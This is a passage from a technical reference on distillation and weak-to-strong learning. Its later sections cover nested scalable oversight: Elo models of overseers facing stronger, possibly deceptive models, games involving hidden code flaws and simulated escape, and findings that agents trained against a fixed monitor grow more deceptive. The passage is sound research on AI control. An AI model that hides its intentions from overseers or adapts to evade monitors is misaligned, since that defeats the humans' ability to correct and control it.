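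Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap, as researchers call the decline with overly strong teachers, in language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They measured each model by its cross-entropy, a loss that is lower when the model predicts held-out text better. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss. In simplified notation, their formula for the student's loss is

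$$L_S = L_T + g(L_T, \tilde L_S)\left(\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{K^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $P$ is the student's parameter count, and $K$ is the amount of text the student trains on. The student would reach a loss of $\tilde L_S$ by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The function $g$ is positive and grows as the teacher improves.

A better teacher lowers the first term and raises the second, because it is harder for the student to imitate. The balance depends on how the teacher's loss compares with $\tilde L_S$. Busbridge and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a difference in learning ability, with a difference in size as a special case. More training makes the student better at imitating, so the best teacher also changes with the training budget, as *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) emphasises.

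If only the teacher's loss matters, an assistant doesn't have to be smaller than the teacher. An earlier version of the teacher with the same loss as a smaller assistant should work equally well and needs no extra training. In 2019, Cho and Hariharan similarly proposed stopping the teacher's training early. The compute required is a serious objection to long chains, since Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training beats distillation when the computing budget must include training even one teacher for a single student.

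Every term in the formula is positive, so it always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, although Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that did better than their teachers. It therefore can't describe the improvement that makes upward chains attractive. It also conflicts with Bao and colleagues' finding that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller is better. This may be because predicting text and solving mathematics problems differ enough that the teacher's size matters in only one of them.

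Results for soft labels may not carry over to hard ones either. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) makes this point about students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. It accepts that these students also show a capacity gap, but questions whether the usual comparisons show how much the gap matters in practice.

### Measuring the distance between two models

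Parameter counts are the easiest measure of spacing, and a natural choice is to multiply the size by the same factor at every link. The experts trained by Bao and colleagues show how uneven the resulting steps in accuracy can be. The 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B experts scored 39.8%, 63.6% and 73.6%, so their remaining error fell by about 27% for each doubling of size. If we apply this rate to a ladder that doubles at every link, we get:

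| Size | Accuracy | Gain over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 39.8% | |
| 1B | 56% | 16 points |
| 2B | 68% | 12 points |
| 4B | 77% | 9 points |
| 8B | 83% | 6 points |

The first doubling in size raises accuracy by more than twice as much as the last. For equal accuracy steps of about 11 points, the sizes would be roughly 0.5B, 0.8B, 1.3B, 2.7B and 8B, so the last step would triple the size while the first would increase it by only about half. With a single intermediate model, Mirzadeh and colleagues' rule would give 1.3B, compared with 2B for equal size ratios and 4.25B for the average of the smallest and largest sizes.

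Accuracy also reflects how well a model has been trained, which size doesn't. *EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into a stronger supervisor, likewise concludes that capability separates weak models from strong ones better than size does. But measuring accuracy requires true labels, and the early 3B model shows that two teachers with similar accuracy can produce students that differ by several points.

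Burns and colleagues describe their gaps in terms of pretraining compute, which combines model size with the amount of training. Knowing the compute gap still isn't enough to tell whether it is too large, because a larger gap reduced the recovered share in chess but raised it on language tasks.

The closest counterpart to the step size $\Delta$ is disagreement, the fraction of examples that two models label differently. We can measure it without true labels, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two models is at most the length of any path between them. A student's error rate is at most its teacher's plus the disagreement between them. Like the linear bound for shifting data, this inequality limits how much worse the student can be than its teacher but can't show that the student is better.

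Disagreeing with the supervisor can also improve accuracy. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of the examples in a two-class task and the student disagrees with it on 25%. For the same size of step, the student's accuracy is 75% if it corrects the supervisor on 20% of the examples and introduces errors on 5%, but 45% if those two percentages are swapped.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students disagreed more with their supervisors, especially where the supervisors were wrong. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor and the largest student, adding a loss term that favors the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the labels, raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% without any intermediate models.

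### Where the comparison with shifting data holds

As with shifting data, a teacher's labels have to be good enough for the next model to learn from. Much larger students learned almost nothing from the smallest chess supervisors, and in plain chains of decreasing size, each model can learn the previous one's mistakes, much as a classifier learns from wrong pseudo-labels. A student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly also doesn't improve on the teacher, just as an unregularised classifier can remain unchanged in gradual self-training.

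The comparison fails when the student is larger and already scores higher than its teacher. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, the 14B model scored about 73% before any teaching and 77.7% after learning from an expert that scored 39.8%. A classifier in gradual self-training has no comparable prior knowledge of the new distribution.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse how a strong model learns from a weak model's labels in two-layer networks. They find that these labels can bring out features the strong model already has from pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses a strong model that learns from a weak model's hard labels. Both papers study a single link, in which one model teaches another, so neither gives a best number of links for a chain.

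The student's prior knowledge also makes the recovered share hard to interpret. The 14B model's best score with a teacher of its own size is 87.3%. If we take that as the ceiling, the direct jump recovers 80% of the gap, but the model had already covered 69% before the teaching began. Measured from its own starting score, it gained only about a third of what was possible.

An intermediate model also contributes less than a real intermediate domain can. In the 120-degree example, a domain observed at 60 degrees showed which way the classes had turned, information that neither end of the path contained. A medium-sized model from the same family probably adds little information that the largest one lacks, unless it has been trained separately on the task.

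There is no known limit on the change in model size per step comparable to the limit of $1/R$ on distribution shift, beyond which a step can reverse every label. A 28-fold jump, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, still improved the student by about five points.

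## The number of levels in a chain of overseers

In bootstrapping, each model teaches the next, and the student can end up better than its teacher. An overseer must instead keep control of a stronger model that may be trying to deceive it. If the overseer fails, every later level relies on an untrustworthy model.

In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger, untrusted one. If this succeeds, the stronger model counts as trusted and oversees the next. Adding levels makes the gap in strength between each model and its overseer smaller, but it also adds chances to fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calculates the number of levels that gives the best chance of success. The calculation doesn't include training data, so an extra level neither brings new data nor splits a fixed amount of data further.

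The worked examples below are this reference's own arithmetic, except where the text attributes them to a paper.

### Ratings for overseer and overseen

Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the overseer has rating $G$ and the model it oversees has rating $H$, the overseer succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(H-G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give 50%. An overseer rated 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about 9%.

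Engels and colleagues use one rating for a model's general capability and two for its skill at a particular oversight game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen. The general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots based on which answers people prefer. The other two come from matches between models of different strengths.

As a model's general capability increases, its rating in either role goes through three stages. The rating is flat while the model is too weak to play the game, rises linearly until the model plays as well as the game allows, and is then flat again. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. If the first overseer is already in the third stage, a more capable one would do no better, so intermediate levels don't help.

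For a chain of $n$ levels with success probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

$$P_n = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

### A gap of 400 points

Suppose that the target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and that a model gains one point in each role for every point of general capability. Let $a$ be the overseer's advantage at zero gap, meaning how far its rating exceeds that of an equally capable model in the overseen role. If $n$ equal levels divide a total gap of $D$, the formula of Engels and colleagues becomes

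$$P_n = \left(1 + 10^{(D/n - a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

For $D = 400$ this gives:

| Levels | Gap per level | Success if $a = 0$ | Success if $a = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 6% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 3% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 2% | 52% |

With no advantage, halving the gap raises each level's success rate from 9% to 24%, but two levels both succeed only about 6% of the time, so one level is better. With a 400-point advantage, halving the gap raises the rate from 50% to 76%, and two levels both succeed about 58% of the time, so two levels are better.

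Splitting therefore helps only if the overseer is reliable across small gaps. For this total gap, two levels beat one when $a$ is above about 174 points, so that each half succeeds at least 46% of the time. A third level never helps, however large the advantage. If the total gap is below about 241 points, a second level doesn't help either, because halving the gap cuts each level's failure rate by less than half.

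### When more levels help

Engels and colleagues find that one level is best when the overseer has no advantage, or a disadvantage, at zero gap. When the advantage is very large, the best number of levels for a gap of $D$ points approaches $D\ln(10)/400$, or about 2.3 levels for every 400 points. For a gap of 1,500 points, the best number is then nine.

A longer chain doesn't make up for a larger gap, though. If we keep the 400-point advantage and double the gap to 800, the best number of levels rises from two to four. Four levels succeed 33% of the time, up from 9% for a direct attempt but below the 58% for the smaller gap.

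The advantage can also change along the chain. Suppose that overseer and overseen start out even, but a model gains two points as an overseer for each point it gains as the overseen. With a total gap of 400 points, one level succeeds 9% of the time, two levels 12%, three levels 11% and four levels 9%. Each level is easier than the one before because the overseers improve faster than the models they oversee.

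Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games: a hidden-role game, a debate with a judge, a game in which one side hides flaws in code and the other looks for them, and a simulated escape attempt. In all but the code game, skill as an overseer rose faster than skill as the overseen model, and the best number of levels increased with the gap. In the code game, the overseen models started lower but improved faster, so two levels were best only over a middle range of gaps, and one was best for larger gaps.

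At a gap of 400 points, their estimates of success with the best number of levels range from 9.4% in the simulated escape to 51.7% in the debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a forum summary by Subhash, Josh and David, three of the paper's authors, puts the chance of success near zero once the gap exceeds about 1,000 points.

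These are extrapolations. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points, so no overseer faced an opponent 400 points stronger. The experiments also tested one level at a time, never a whole chain.

Later work has added little to the estimates themselves. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), which is about deception in negotiations, repeats the "below 52%" figure without measuring it again. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various risks change with model size and cites only Engels and colleagues on how oversight success falls as the capability gap grows. Other papers from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on individual assumptions.

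### Do failures at different levels coincide?

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures at different levels are independent. But *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can inherit the biases of the models they monitor and fail together.

Shared flaws are a serious problem when several overseers check the same thing. An unreviewed forum note, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, shows this for a form of debate that combines many pieces of evidence by majority vote. If all the pieces depend on the same hidden mistake, adding more doesn't reduce the chance of error.

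In a chain of levels, overlapping failures have the opposite effect. One failure is enough to break the chain, so for given success rates it is better if the failures happen in the same runs. For the 400-point gap and the 400-point advantage, the possibilities are:

| Levels | Success of each level | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
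| 2 | 76% | 52% | 58% | 76% |
| 3 | 82% | 47% | 56% | 82% |
| 4 | 85% | 40% | 52% | 85% |

Two levels are better than one in every column. Beyond that, the best number depends on how much the failures overlap. If the failures always coincide, more levels are always better.

The table holds each level's success rate fixed, which may be too optimistic. In the games, the overseer always tries to win, but in a real chain the second overseer is a model that has only passed the first level's checks, possibly by hiding its intentions. If so, the second level's success rate could be well below what the ratings predict.

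*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that adding judges provides no new information if each judge sees only the output of the one before. Nested oversight avoids this problem as long as each trusted model examines the next one directly, but a person who reads only the last overseer's report still faces it.

### Do ratings predict success?

Some later experiments fit the general pattern. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) had language models of three sizes look for signs of cheating in other models' written reasoning. Larger monitors caught more cheating, and stronger models were harder to catch, but a monitor with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested all 16 pairings of four model sizes as judge and agent, and ordinary model judges were less accurate with larger agents.

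The method of judging matters as well as the size of the gap. The FormalJudge method uses the model only to extract individual facts and has a logic solver reason about them. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent far more accurately than the best ordinary judge did. A better method can therefore give an overseer the advantage at small gaps that makes a chain worthwhile, but if it works as well across a large gap, it may make the chain unnecessary.

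Other results cast doubt on general capability as a predictor. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that nine monitors fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best achievable accuracy, with no detectable relation between shortfall and capability. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relation. But telling the models what to compare reduced the average shortfall from 41 to 16 points in the seven models tested both ways, which suggests that much of the shortfall was not due to a lack of capability.

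*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested models that supervise other agents at work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, tied for first place with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and these two wrote by far the most reasoning at each check. The amount of reasoning may therefore matter as much as capability, though the ranking is uncertain because only three of the ten pairwise differences between supervisors were statistically significant.

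A larger model isn't always harder to oversee. Canale cites a preprint in which, with a lie detector that catches 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model. The trend was not robust for detectors that catch fewer than 80% of lies.

Success can also change while the capability gap stays the same. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) trained agents under a fixed monitor and found that deception first declined and then rose sharply. When the monitor was updated during training, even a weaker monitor eventually kept deception about as low as the original did. A single rating for each model can't represent this, because the result depends on which side has adapted more recently.

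### Is a failed level final?

In the model of Engels and colleagues, one failure ends the chain. Suppose instead that someone notices a fraction $r$ of failures before they do harm and runs the level again, with the same chance of success each time. This multiplies the odds of eventually passing the level by $1/(1-r)$.

If $r$ is 90%, the odds are ten times as high, which is the same as adding 400 points to the overseer's rating. This turns the first case in the 400-point example into the second. An overseer with no advantage at zero gap would then succeed 50, 58, 56 and 52% of the time with one, two, three and four levels, instead of 9, 6, 3 and 2%. Recovery can therefore change whether splitting the gap helps.

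A rate of 90% may be hard to achieve because the most serious failures are the ones that go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce an overly optimistic safety assessment, which could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error. The experiment with the fixed monitor also suggests that repeated attempts give the overseen model opportunities to adapt.

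Engels and colleagues consider the harsher case in which people must repeat the whole procedure at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. If each run has a 10% chance of failing, their formula puts the chance of still being in control after seven runs below 50%.

### From games to real supervision

Engels and colleagues note that they prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to, and that Chatbot Arena is an imperfect measure of capability. They also consider their games relatively simple and recommend testing the framework in more realistic settings.

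In the code game, more capable models succeeded more often at inserting hidden flaws, and so earned higher ratings, mainly because more of their flaws worked. A working flaw from a stronger model was no more likely to escape the overseer than one from a weaker model. The higher ratings therefore reflect coding ability more than skill at deception, so they are a poor basis for predicting how well a stronger model would hide its intentions elsewhere.

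The first overseer in a real chain may also be a person. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, and they reanalyse earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple oversight protocol. If the same bias affects every attempt at the first level, repeating the attempt won't help much.

### The cost of another level

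An extra step in gradual self-training adds estimation error, but later rounds can remove most of it, as in the rotating-cluster model. Adding a level of oversight, by contrast, multiplies the chance of success by a number below 1, and no later level can make up for it. With a 400-point gap and a 400-point advantage, a chain of ten levels succeeds 31% of the time and a chain of a hundred less than 0.01%.

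The closest equivalent to a fixed total of data would be a fixed total of checking effort. Dividing it among more levels would leave less for each. If effort matters as much as *ReplayRCA* suggests, the best number of levels would be lower than the Elo formula gives.

Gradual self-training can also fail irreversibly, but in the cluster model, sufficiently short steps prevent this if there is enough data. In the Elo model, a level can fail even when there is no capability gap, and it still fails 9% of the time when the overseer has a 400-point advantage.
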